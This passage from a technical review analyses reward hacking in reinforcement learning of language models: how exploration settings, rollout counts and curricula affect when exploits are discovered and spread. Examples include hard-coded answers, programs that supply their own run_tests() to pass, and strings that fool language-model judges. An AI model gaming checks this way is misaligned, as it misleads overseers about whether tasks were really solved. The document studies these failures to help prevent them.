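*H*ₜ is the entropy at that position, and for GRPO α is 0.4 and κ is 2. The trainer treats *H*ₜ as a fixed number, so this term doesn't push the model to become less certain, as an entropy bonus in the objective would. Where the model was unsure, the term strengthens learning from successful responses and reduces the penalty on failed ones. The cap limits this reduction to half of each token's penalty.

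Cheng and colleagues chose entropy because it was higher at words that connect steps of an argument, in sentences where the model checks its work, and in steps that the base model rarely writes.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with entropy-shaped advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
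| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 63.6% |

Pass@1 was 0.7 to 2.8 points higher than with GRPO in these four comparisons. Some of the differences in the table amount to a single AIME problem. Plain GRPO raised the mathematics model's pass@256 on both tests, which is a counterexample to the usual narrowing.

### Bonuses for rare answers

Reinforcement learning has long used counts to encourage exploration, by paying an agent more for actions it has seldom tried. A language model can write far too many different texts for counting to work directly, but a mathematics problem usually draws fewer than 50 distinct final answers. Song and colleagues therefore count answers. If the model has given answer *a* to problem *x* a total of *N* times, the bonus is

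$$b(x,a)=\min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

The trainer multiplies this by a coefficient *c* of 0.1 or 0.2 and adds it to the advantage. In this form, the bonus helped models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it led the models to revisit wrong answers, even though there was nothing more to learn about them.

A better version subtracts a constant, *b*₀, from the bonus. With *b*₀ = 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more than four times. If every response in the group is correct, the trainer drops the bonus, because otherwise it would penalize correct answers.

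Counting over the whole of training does not guarantee variety at any one moment. A model could collect the bonus by giving the same neglected answer in every rollout of a batch. Song and colleagues therefore also tested a penalty for repetition within the group:

$$b_i=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\{a_i=a_j\}$$

The sum counts the other responses that give the same answer. The table shows scores at the end of training on a subset of *DAPO*'s problems, averaged over four mathematics tests and three runs.

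| Method | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Repetition penalty | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The count bonus with a constant subtracted had the best pass@1, and the repetition penalty had the best pass@32. The pass@32 gains for Qwen are about as large as the variation between runs.

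The repetition penalty is a simple form of semantic diversity, meaning variety in what responses mean and not in how the model words them. *Semantic entropy* measures this over a whole set of responses:

$$H_{\mathrm{SE}}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

Each *C*ᵢ is a cluster of responses with the same meaning, which in mathematics is usually the same final answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses this quantity only to order training problems from easy to hard, so its results don't show what a bonus for semantic entropy would do.

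He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, sought variety without a bonus. Their method, ROVER, estimates how likely a response would be to pass if the model chose every later token at random, and samples tokens according to these estimates:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\rho}$$

*Q* is the estimated chance of passing after token *a* in context *s*, and ρ controls how heavily the model weights tokens with high *Q*. On three competition benchmarks, He and colleagues report gains of 8.2 points in pass@1 and 16.8 points in pass@256 over existing methods.

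### Rewards computed on pass@k

Developers can also train directly on pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) scores rollouts jointly, rewarding a set of responses according to its best member. The method works for any *k* up to the group size. Larger *k* let the model solve more and harder problems, and lowering *k* during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The method also restarted learning on difficult tasks where ordinary training had stalled. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that rewarding pass@k made outputs more varied and then improved accuracy.

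The factor *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) distinguishes such a reward from the usual one, for which the factor is always 1. With *k* = 8, it is 5.1 when one response in 16 passes, 1.07 when a quarter pass and 0.06 when half pass. Training effort therefore shifts to problems that the model rarely solves. A group with no passing responses still provides no signal. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) also finds that earlier estimators can overstate advantages, and proposes one whose advantages average zero.

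### Varied groups without high token entropy

GRPO needs rollouts that earn different rewards, and high token entropy is only one way to get them. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model how well to perform. They first fine-tune it on successful and failed attempts at multi-step tool use, each labelled with a marker for high or low reward. During reinforcement learning, the trainer draws a marker at random for each rollout, so a group contains both attempts meant to succeed and attempts meant to fail.

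If a share *p* of rollouts gets the high marker and the two markers lead to average rewards that differ by at least *d*, the expected variance of rewards in a group of *G* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]\geq\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,d^2$$

Token entropy does not appear in this bound, so the model can be almost certain of every token, as long as the marker changes which tokens it is certain of. Zhong and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, spread is the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group. Both spread and entropy are averaged over the last 70 steps.

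| Initial fine-tuning | Markers in GRPO | Entropy | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | No | 0.216 | 3.22 | 48.75% |
| Successes only | Yes | 0.317 | 3.51 | 46.25% |
| Successes and failures | No | 0.066 | 3.46 | 73.75% |
| Successes and failures | Yes | 0.037 | 3.58 | 85.00% |

The run with the lowest entropy had the widest spread in reward and the highest accuracy. Its entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037 during training while its reward improved. However, the accuracies come in steps of 1.25 points, which implies a test of only about 80 tasks, and most of the gain came from the initial fine-tuning. Spread in reward also doesn't measure variety in method, so a group could have a wide spread even if all its successes used the same approach.

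The markers could keep reinforcing an exploit even after it dominates the rollouts. In ordinary GRPO, if a hard-coded program makes up 15 of 16 rollouts and the other rollout fails, the program's advantage is only 0.26, and it drops to zero once all 16 pass. If low-reward markers made half of the group fail, the program's advantage would stay at 1. Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

### What the bonuses would pay a hard-coded program

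None of these studies counted exploits, so the effect of the bonuses on the grid problem has to be calculated from their formulas. The calculation below uses groups of 16 and assumes that all non-exploits fail except where stated. For the entropy-shaped version, it uses the advantage of the program's opening token, whose entropy is 0.80 while the exploit is rare and 0.11 once it is common. For the two bonuses of Song and colleagues, *c* is 0.2 and the model has already written the common exploit 1,000 times.

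| Method | Exploit is the only pass | Exploit and three honest programs pass | 15 exploits | 16 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.87 | 1.73 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Entropy-shaped advantages | 4.19 | 2.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Count bonus minus 0.5 | 3.97 | 1.83 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty | 3.87 | 1.73 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

While the exploit is rare, the bonuses add at most about 19% to the reward from the check. They probably have a larger indirect effect by keeping unusual programs in the rollouts. The entropy-shaped term gives any successful program the same addition at the same position, so it does not favour the exploit over honest programs. Once the exploit is common, the count bonus removes over a third of its advantage and the repetition penalty removes about two-thirds. When all 16 rollouts are exploits, only the repetition penalty still discourages the exploit, because the count bonus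 switches off when every response passes. The count bonus and repetition penalty would treat a dominant honest solution in the same way.

Rewarding pass@8 would give a rare exploit about five times the usual reward if nothing else in the group passed. The exploit would get almost no reward if honest programs already passed most of the time. Once an exploit had become common, both it and any honest program that might replace it would get almost no reward, because the problem would already count as solved.

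ROVER would not reward rarity, but its idealised form favours short programs because random tokens are far more likely to complete a short list of answers than a long algorithm. The practical version starts from a trained language model, which may weaken this preference.

The effect of the count bonus and the repetition penalty depends heavily on when two programs count as the same answer. If the trainer compares only their outputs on the visible tests, the hard-coded program and the correct one count as the same, and neither is rewarded for being different. If it compares outputs on many inputs, all correct programs still form one group, but exploits can differ. A hard-coded program that returns 0 for unknown grids is then a different answer from one that returns 1, and the model could keep earning the bonus by changing that number. This can't happen on a mathematics problem with one correct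 answer, because any new answer fails the check.

These methods include some safeguards against gaming. Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update so that a model cannot learn to earn the bonus by changing only the last line. This safeguard would be hard to copy in programming, where the answer is the whole program. *Count Counts* (2025) adds a count-based bonus to the advantage and limits its size. It also ignores Python code in mathematics responses when no tools are available, because such code would look new without helping.

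Models have gamed at least one bonus. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier work that rewarded a model for using words associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait" and "verify", and the model learned to repeat the words without doing the reasoning.

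## How a rare exploit is found and comes to dominate

Before an exploit dominates a training run, the model has to sample it, later updates have to make it common, and it has to displace the legitimate solutions that earn the same reward. A control such as clip-higher may speed up one of these stages without affecting another.

Exploits that are found early don't always spread quickly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a language model acting as judge. They added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a rigid output format. They dated onset to the step at which two measures passed set thresholds: the gap between scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that had the feature. On instruction-following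 tasks, onset came at step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise, but the format then spread more slowly. Even when told to use the format, the model did so in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In two of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

### The wait for a first exploit

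Let *p* be the probability that a single rollout is an exploit that the check accepts. The chance that a step with *n* rollouts contains at least one is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

and the average wait is 1/*P* steps.

| Probability per rollout | 256 rollouts per step | 1,024 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00029 | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.000001 | 3,900 steps | 980 steps |

Individual runs would vary widely around these averages. At *p* = 0.00029 and 256 rollouts per step, half of all runs would find an exploit within 10 steps, but one in 20 would still not have found one after 40.

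Quadrupling the rollouts cuts the wait for a very rare exploit to about a quarter, but a modest rise in temperature could shorten it more. If the rarer exploit depends on a single choice between two tokens, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 makes it ten times more frequent, and the wait with 256 rollouts drops from 3,900 steps to about 390. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a higher temperature also introduces errors into the rest of the program.

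The formula treats *p* as constant, but entropy collapse can lower it before the exploit is first sampled. If *p* halved every 100 steps, an exploit that starts at 0.00029 would still be found in almost every run. One that starts at 0.000001 would be found in only about 4% of runs with 256 rollouts per step, however long they lasted. If *p* stayed constant, 63% of runs would find the rarer exploit within 3,900 steps. Controls that prevent entropy collapse should therefore matter most for discovering very rare exploits.

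### How rare exploits are early in training

The value of 0.00029 comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group that measured how often a model exploits flawed checks at successive points in its training. The group generated programming problems, each with one flawed check and one secure check. One flawed check, for example, skipped every test if the program contained a particular phrase. EleutherAI kept only problems that DeepSeek's V3 model had failed to solve, and each prompt included a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit.

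EleutherAI then trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on written examples of some kinds of exploit and tested it on others. The training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the measured rates show how exploiting spreads from one kind of flaw to another with the help of hints. They don't estimate what a model would do in an ordinary RLVR run.

The model exploited the check in 0.029% of attempts at the first checkpoint, 1.1% at checkpoint 25, 35% at checkpoint 76 and 61% at checkpoint 228. The first figure is very uncertain because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.07%. At 256 rollouts per step, an exploit would then appear on average once every 6 to 160 steps.

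Four kinds of exploit did not appear before checkpoint 25. They were generally more complicated, such as searching the running test program's memory for the expected answer. At each earlier checkpoint, EleutherAI sampled 62 problems of these kinds 64 times each, about 4,000 attempts in total, and saw no exploits. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.00075. At that rate, a training run with 256 rollouts per step would produce an exploit in about six steps. A developer who sees no exploits in a few thousand samples before training therefore can't conclude that training will take long to produce one.

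EleutherAI also tried to estimate the early rates with less sampling. It used importance sampling, which creates circumstances that make a rare event more common, then corrects for how unlikely those circumstances were. A copy of the model, fine-tuned to exploit, wrote the opening words of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. At the first checkpoint, this gave a rate of 0.000000003, about 100,000 times too low. At that rate, an exploit would be expected after 1.3 million steps instead of about 14. The estimates became much more accurate once exploits were common. Their trend also predicted which kinds of exploit would emerge, though mainly in an easy test that compared models trained on exploits with models trained on other data.

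The early estimates were so low because the openings began with reasoning about exploits, and most early exploits came about in another way. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Reasoning without any exploit words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that the flawed check accepted. The evidence is limited, because the first two rows cover only 60 exploits and a model can describe a trick without using any of the listed words. Beigi and colleagues found a closer link between understanding an exploit and using it, but they measured it at the end of training. Their smallest model showed little understanding of its evaluator when probed directly and hacked at a rate of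 0.08, while base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed much more and hacked at rates of 0.45 to 0.50. Both findings could be true if a model first stumbles on an exploit and later learns to plan it.

If first exploits are often accidents, exploration controls can speed up their discovery just by making unusual programs more frequent, even if they don't make the model more inclined to cheat.

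### From one reward to a common response

In a group of 16 responses, a newly found exploit gets an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only response that passes, 1.0 if eight pass and zero if all 16 pass. The exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the model otherwise fails.

The earlier calculation for clip-higher, in which a token's probability rises by the full clipping limit each time, gives a rough idea of how fast an exploit could then grow. Suppose the exploit depends on one token that starts with a probability of 0.0001, can appear at the same point in every rollout, and becomes more likely only in steps where the model samples it. The table shows how many steps the token needs on average to reach a probability of 0.5.

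| Sampling | Upper limit of 0.2 | Upper limit of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Token appears in every step | 47 steps | 35 steps |
| 1,024 rollouts per step | 96 steps | 72 steps |
| 256 rollouts per step | 268 steps | 203 steps |

With 256 rollouts and a limit of 0.2, about three-quarters of this time passes before the token's probability reaches 0.0006. Most of the delay is the wait for the token's next few appearances, so anything that makes it appear more often also speeds up its reinforcement.

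Real updates often fall well short of this ideal. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) also assumed that training raises each successful response to the clipping limit, then tested this on a model that writes mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. They compared the probabilities of correct proofs before and after GRPO training on 800 problems. Training usually made likely proofs more likely, but it almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. They suspect the optimiser causes this, because the GRPO objective itself does not favour likely responses. The less likely correct answer also lost probability in the earlier three-answer example.

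More updates per batch reduced this bias, because the likely proofs reached the clipping limit first and later updates then applied to the unlikely ones. He and colleagues reversed the bias by combining two updates per batch with a bonus they call the unlikeliness reward. The bonus multiplies the reward of a passing response by 0.75 if it is the most likely in its group and by almost 1 if it is the least likely. Suppose three honest programs and one hard-coded program pass in a group of 16, and the hard-coded one is the least likely of the 16. Its advantage would rise from 1.73 to 2.17, while the honest programs' advantages would fall to between 1.5 and 1.6. But the bonus ranks responses by the probability of their complete text, which tends to be higher for short responses. A short list of remembered answers could therefore rank as likely even if the model seldom hard-codes, and the bonus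 would then favour the honest programs.

### A test of discovery and reinforcement

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how these two stages combine. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, and a language model judged each answer against the known correct one. Some language-model judges accept an answer that is only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind.

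These made up only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200. In a run against a judge known to be exploitable, the model wrote just five in 76,800 training responses, and exploitation never became common.

To make onset observable, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to write the patterns more often. Before each run, they calculated every pattern's exposure, meaning the expected number of rewarded responses per step:

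$$\text{exposure}=n\times\hat p\times a$$

Here *p̂* is the share of the model's responses that show the pattern, and *a* is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. Onset is defined as the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the share of accepted wrong answers with the pattern is at least five percentage points above its starting value.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure reached onset first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two patterns. The model wrote one more often, while the judge accepted the other more readily. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern was exploited first in all six runs.

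The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Each pattern in the main runs appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset, far more than the 47 gains in the idealised calculation. If an exploit with a probability of 0.00029 also needed at least 234 rewards, a run with 256 rollouts per step would take about 14 steps to produce the first and about 3,150 to produce all 234 at the initial rate. The true delay would be shorter because the rate would rise as training reinforced the exploit, but at these probabilities first discovery would still account for little of the time to onset.

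That extrapolation goes well beyond the conditions Lyu and colleagues tested. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, about 26 times the exposure in this example, reached onset within 300 steps. Deng and colleagues, who count onset from 50% of rollouts, found that a model's initial hacking rate does not by itself determine when onset occurs. Lyu and colleagues also kept the temperature at 1 and the clipping limits at 0.2 and 0.28 throughout, so their runs don't show what changing these settings would do.

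Their comparison of hard and easy problems is evidence that the advantage matters. Of 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and random seed, seven had exploitation only on hard problems, and none had it only on easy ones. The vulnerable judges initially accepted 19–23% of all responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

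### When exploits gain on honest solutions

Once both exploits and honest solutions pass, the reward alone can't determine which will dominate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for when exploits make up a growing share of the passing responses. For each of three groups of responses (exploits, honest solutions and failures), let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. It is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to raise that probability fastest in relative terms. If *q* is the share of passing responses that are exploits, then *q* grows exactly when

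$$(s_{\text{exploit}}-s_{\text{honest}})\cdot(s_{\text{honest}}-s_{\text{fail}})+q\,\lVert s_{\text{exploit}}-s_{\text{honest}}\rVert^2>0$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours honest solutions over failures also favours exploits over honest solutions. Suppose that on the grid problem most failures are long programs that run out of time, honest programs are shorter, and hard-coded ones are shortest. Learning to write shorter programs would then help honest solutions but help exploits more. Leakage is negative if honest programs differ from failures by working through the problem more carefully, since hard-coded programs don't do this.

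The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passing responses, so updates reinforce an exploit more strongly as it becomes more common, which can make it more common still.

In the simplest case, the model chooses between one honest solution, one exploit and one failure, each with its own logit. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the exploit gains on the honest solution only if it already makes up more than half of the passing responses. This matches the earlier example, where an exploit at 30% lost ground to an honest program at 60%.

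Moya and colleagues also simulated a model whose responses share four weights, so that changing one response affects others. They started with two-thirds of responses passing and varied the initial share of exploits among the passing responses and the features of the failing ones.

| Leakage | Initial share of exploits | Hack bias | Sum | Honest solutions during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Increase |
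| −1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Increase, then decrease |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Decrease |
| +1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Increase briefly, then decrease |
| −3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Increase |

With leakage of −1 and an initial share of 0.3, the share of exploits grows from the start. Honest solutions also become more frequent for a while because failures are disappearing, which can hide the problem. The last two rows start with the same mix of exploits and honest solutions but end differently because their failures have different features.

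The condition assumes a fixed check that never rejects an honest solution, exact gradients and very small steps. It also describes only the current moment, since the gradients change during training. To test whether the pattern holds in ordinary training, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a digit-replacement task and then trained it with GRPO. The check covered only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. After 20 rounds, the share of responses that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

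But exploits already made up 56% of the passing responses when GRPO began, and 61% in a second version of the experiment. These runs show that a common exploit can eliminate honest solutions within a few updates, but not that a rare exploit can overtake common honest solutions.

Theory suggests that a rare exploit will have difficulty overtaking a more common honest solution. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO as competition between different approaches to the same problem. When the check rewards several correct approaches equally, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. The same would apply to an exploit that the check accepts as reliably as an honest solution. Random variation between finite groups can change this outcome, but its typical size is proportional to one over the square root of the number of rollouts. Clipping has no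 first-order effect on the competition when steps are small, so clip-higher should matter mainly when updates are large enough for many tokens to reach the clipping limits.

The two-stage account of narrowing implies that a rare exploit has a better chance of becoming dominant if it passes more reliably than the honest attempts. Lyu and colleagues saw one exploit take over from another in three of four runs with the same design. By step 300 of those runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often had completely replaced the one exploited first. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could earn a positive advantage on average. In the fourth run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the model's responses, and the first one stayed dominant.

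An exploit can also spread because it often occurs together with good work. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a feature that was more common in good responses than in bad ones was reinforced along with them. On instruction-following tasks, the odds of finding the feature in a good response, relative to a bad one, were 1.09 for the rewarded words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. Onset came at steps 116, 301 and 478, respectively. This pattern fits the idea of positive leakage, but it is weak evidence for a general rule because there were only six exploited combinations across both tasks.

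### Why exploration could help either side

Exploration controls can't distinguish honest solutions from exploits. Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer exploits without also reducing honest solutions. The record would be identical if the two groups swapped labels, so a correction that removes exploits under one labelling removes honest solutions under the other. The argument should also apply to temperature, clipping limits, entropy terms and novelty bonuses, because none of them uses independent information about correctness, though a control could still help on a particular task. When Moya and colleagues added such information by auditing a quarter of the passing responses and adjusting the updates accordingly, correctness in the digit task reached 95.2%.

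Without audits, more exploration should lead the model to find both honest solutions and exploits sooner. Suppose that on a hard problem the model finds an honest solution in 0.2% of rollouts and an exploit in 0.02%, and that each depends on one choice between two tokens. The exploit would appear first about one time in 11. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 would make the honest solution 2.8 times as frequent and the exploit 4.1 times as frequent. The exploit's frequency would increase by a larger factor because it is rarer, and it would then appear first about one time in eight.

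Sampling more rollouts per group would not have the same effect on whether the exploit or an honest solution appears first, but it would make them more likely to appear together. A group of 16 that contains the exploit has a 3% chance of also containing an honest solution, and a group of 64 has a 12% chance. If both appear, the honest solution would share the reinforcement and might become common enough to keep the exploit from spreading.

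The proof-writing experiments offer some evidence that reinforcing rare successes can help a model find more legitimate solutions. With the unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 problems during training, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. The KL penalty was also five times larger, so the unlikeliness reward may not account for the whole gain. Lean verifies every step of a proof, so the reward had little opportunity to reinforce exploits as well.

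With a weaker check, whether exploration helps honest solutions or exploits may depend on when it happens. Early in training, it can establish an honest solution before an exploit has earned many rewards. Later, it can keep a rare exploit in the rollouts until that exploit overtakes honest attempts that pass less reliably. It is harder for an honest solution to overtake an exploit that the check always accepts, because the honest solution cannot have a higher pass rate.

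## How rollouts, starting probability and curriculum shift exploit onset

Researchers have tested the number of rollouts per prompt more directly than most other sampling controls. The main evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who recorded 325 GRPO runs on medium and hard LeetCode problems using two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million rollouts.

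Only 20 of these runs used the visible-examples loophole from the grid problem. In the other 305, the prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the program but does not include its code. If the model's program contains its own run_tests(), the check runs that version. A model can therefore earn full reward by writing tests that its program is sure to pass.

Onset is again the first step with at least 50% hacks, or the last step if a run never reaches 50%. For the run_tests() loophole, the hack label is broader than the usual definition of an exploit. It covers programs that fail the real tests but pass their own, failed attempts at this, and correct programs that come with a harmful test function, such as one that accepts a placeholder solution.

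### More rollouts per prompt

Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt and found that more rollouts could make exploits appear earlier. They attribute this to discovery, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. This agrees with the waiting-time formula.

But more rollouts also change the gradient estimate. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raises the batch from 256 responses to 1,024. Each group's mean becomes less noisy, and a lone success gets a larger advantage. The table shows this for an exploit with a probability of 0.001 per rollout, on a prompt where every other response fails.

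| Rollouts per prompt | Groups that contain the exploit | Advantage of a lone exploit | Weight after averaging over the group | Average push per group, relative to 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 3.87 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 5.57 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 7.94 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

On such prompts, four times as many rollouts double the average reinforcement per step. Where honest programs often pass, the exploit's advantage depends mostly on their pass rate, so the average reinforcement hardly changes with group size. The optimiser also rescales updates, so these figures are only a rough guide to how far the weights move. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from earlier discovery of the exploit. A run with 64 rollouts for each of four prompts would help separate them, because it would keep the batch at 256 responses.

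Onset is measured in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt takes four times as much sampling as a step with 16. The larger groups therefore reach onset after fewer total rollouts only if they need less than a quarter of the steps.

The sampler settings limit how far the result carries over to other training runs. All the runs used a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, so they give no evidence on how temperature affects onset. These settings would remove the rare token in the earlier two-token example, so no number of rollouts could find an exploit that begins with it. The experimenters also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the models wrote their programs without reasoning at length first, and the runs give only indirect evidence on models that reason before they answer.

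### Predicting onset with a simulator

Full training runs are an expensive way to compare settings, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator, called SimHack, that tracks only how often the model produces each kind of outcome. For each problem, it stores the starting probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else. It also stores two shifts, δ, which measure how far training has moved the log-odds of a correct program and of a hack. Without a smoothing term, each shift changes as follows:

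$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\eta_t\,(m_t\,\delta_t+b_t)$$

Here η is the learning rate. At each step, the simulator draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and weights them by a GRPO-style advantage to determine *m* and *b*. The factor *m* strengthens or weakens an existing shift, and *b* adds a new one. Both can carry effects between problems, so rewarding a hack on one can make hacking more likely on another.

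The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the median onset for eight configurations of the larger model, each run ten times, with an average error of 11.3%. Using the median of five real runs to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the eight configurations more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85, against 0.67 for the five-run medians.

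One of the eight settings makes both average errors misleadingly low. With a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, both errors were exactly zero. This would happen if no real or simulated run reached 50%, because the last step would then count as the onset for every run. Without this setting, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

Running the simulator takes little compute, but producing its inputs takes much more. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. The starting probabilities come from 1,024 samples on each of 992 problems, or about a million responses, roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates. A developer simulating a different temperature would presumably have to collect these samples again, because temperature changes the starting probabilities.

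The fitted values of *b* also suggest which problems do most to spread hacking. In the visible-examples environment, the grid-colouring problem, with its three remembered answers, has the largest estimated effect. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first than faulty algorithms that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated training. An exploit's initial frequency is therefore a poor predictor of how far it will spread to other problems.

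### Reordering the same problems

Changing the order of the training problems can shift exploit onset substantially, even with the same model, problems and sampler. Deng and colleagues tried a random order, one that began with the problems the model solved most often, one that put hack-prone problems first, and one that put them last. They also hand-designed curricula to delay hacking and chose four that looked promising in the simulator.

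In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with the four selected curricula than with the four simpler orders. Simulated and real onsets correlated at 0.79 across all eight. The easy-first order was among the earliest to reach onset, possibly because it leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest programs pass and an exploit has little competition.

The comparison group includes the easy-first order, so the gain over a random order alone may be smaller than 96.6%. But any run that never reached 50% has its onset recorded too early, which would make the delay look shorter than it was.

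The selected curricula also had a 4.7% higher relative rate of correct, non-hacking programs before onset, a modest gain given nearly twice as many steps of useful training. But they caused a large delay in onset without changing the temperature, clipping limits or entropy terms, so comparisons of exploration settings need to keep the problem order fixed.

### Starting probability in otherwise similar runs

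Prime Intellect varied the starting probability by rewarding different words. In each run, Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a different word. The table shows how long each word took to appear in half of the responses. The third column is calculated from the starting frequency and the batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Expected responses with the word per batch | Steps to 50% |
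|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by the end of training at step 100. Rarity delayed the hack but did not prevent it.

According to Prime Intellect, above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling saves three to five steps, and the relationship flattens below that. The table supports the first claim but not the flattening. "Copper" and "ocean" took almost equally long, but going from "midnight" down to "ocean" added about 15 steps per halving, and "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper". The frequencies of the three rarest words exactly match one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses. If they were measured that way, the true order of these words is uncertain.

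The relationship was steeper in Lyu and colleagues' judge experiments, where halving the number of rewarded responses per step roughly doubled the time to onset. The expected policy-gradient update predicts this pattern for rare responses because it raises a response's logit in proportion to the response's probability. If every step instead multiplied the probability by about the same factor, each doubling would correspond to a fixed number of steps. The optimiser and learning rate probably influence which pattern appears, and the learning rate was 100 times higher in the word experiment.

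In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed the starting point through fine-tuning. Their models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They returned one file with the expression and another with the test. Because a model could edit both files, it could change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The training reward came from the returned files, while a separate check used the original numbers and target.

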